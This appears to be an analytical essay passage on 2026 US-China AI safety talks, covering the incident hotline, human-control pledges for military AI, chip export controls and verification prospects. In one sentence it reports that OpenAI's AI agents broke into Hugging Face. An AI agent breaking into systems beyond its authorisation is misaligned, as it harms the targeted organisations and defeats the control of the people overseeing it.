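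When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for "SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the same two results but calls the technology AI. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the new term SI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording".

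Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, run the dialogue and held a first session during September's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. So the people discussing AI safety are also negotiating tariffs and rare earths. A concession in one area could help in another, but a trade dispute could stop the safety talks.

The incident channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. If American agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, as the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in an article cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But days before the leaders met again, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen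 after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither government appears to have published a list of them. The next day, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations".

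| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI never acts alone in major military actions | AI always remains under human control |
| Rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | More communication and coordination on safety, with no mechanism described |
| Chips | Restrictions continue and tighten | Not mentioned in the official summary of the meeting |

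The two descriptions of human control cover different dangers. An army of autonomous drones that perfectly obeyed a government would satisfy Xi's wording but break the rule Bessent described. A laboratory that lost control of a civilian model would violate Xi's principle but not Bessent's rule. Neither limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

Xi's principle was not new either. At the White House in September, he had asked for AI to stay under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. In November 2024, he and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, that understanding would extend to other major military operations, which would be the most specific result of the year.

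EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate. Trump can reject global rules and still accept a few bilateral ones without contradicting himself, especially if they cost American companies little. But he told Fox News that he would not support regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". A halt on frontier training would almost certainly do that, so his position is hardly compatible with the Institute's agreement.

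### Talks and bloc-building in the same weeks

The United States built up its bloc while preparing for the Shenzhen summit. On November 11, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's plan to share testing methods with Beijing. Four days later, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that the rule on remote access to chips took effect the day the presidents met. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), but Xi met Trump anyway.

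So a loose pact and tighter chip controls did not prevent talks. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by AsiaOne, said Beijing saw such moves as "a natural part of the relationship". Beijing also wanted to keep talking to preserve the trade truce and win concessions on Taiwan. But the coalition it was tolerating had no joint laboratory or plan to build superintelligence, and China might react quite differently to a project that did.

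The talks covered a hotline and a rule about human involvement in military decisions, which don't weaken either government's position in the race. Limits on training would weaken it, so the talks do little to show whether a coalition would help or hinder the kind of agreement that O'Keefe or the Institute wants.

There is some evidence that a lead makes a government more willing to negotiate. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the discussions with China. But Chan also thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

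But the two-stage argument also requires the leader to give up part of its advantage once it has one, and American officials showed no interest in that. Bessent told CNBC that "we must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said in September that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Chinese supplement to the Los Angeles Times. An allied coalition seeking a decisive lead is hard to reconcile with that condition. Wang gave up nothing by saying this, though, since China is behind and would benefit most if the leader held back.

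The coalition's controls could still help an agreement. Data centres that rent out advanced chips now have a reason to find out which customers have a parent company in China and how much computing power they use. Treaty inspectors would need the same kind of records for all large customers in every country. The allies are building part of a verification system in order to keep China out, and it could support an agreement if they were willing to let Beijing inspect American and allied data centres too.
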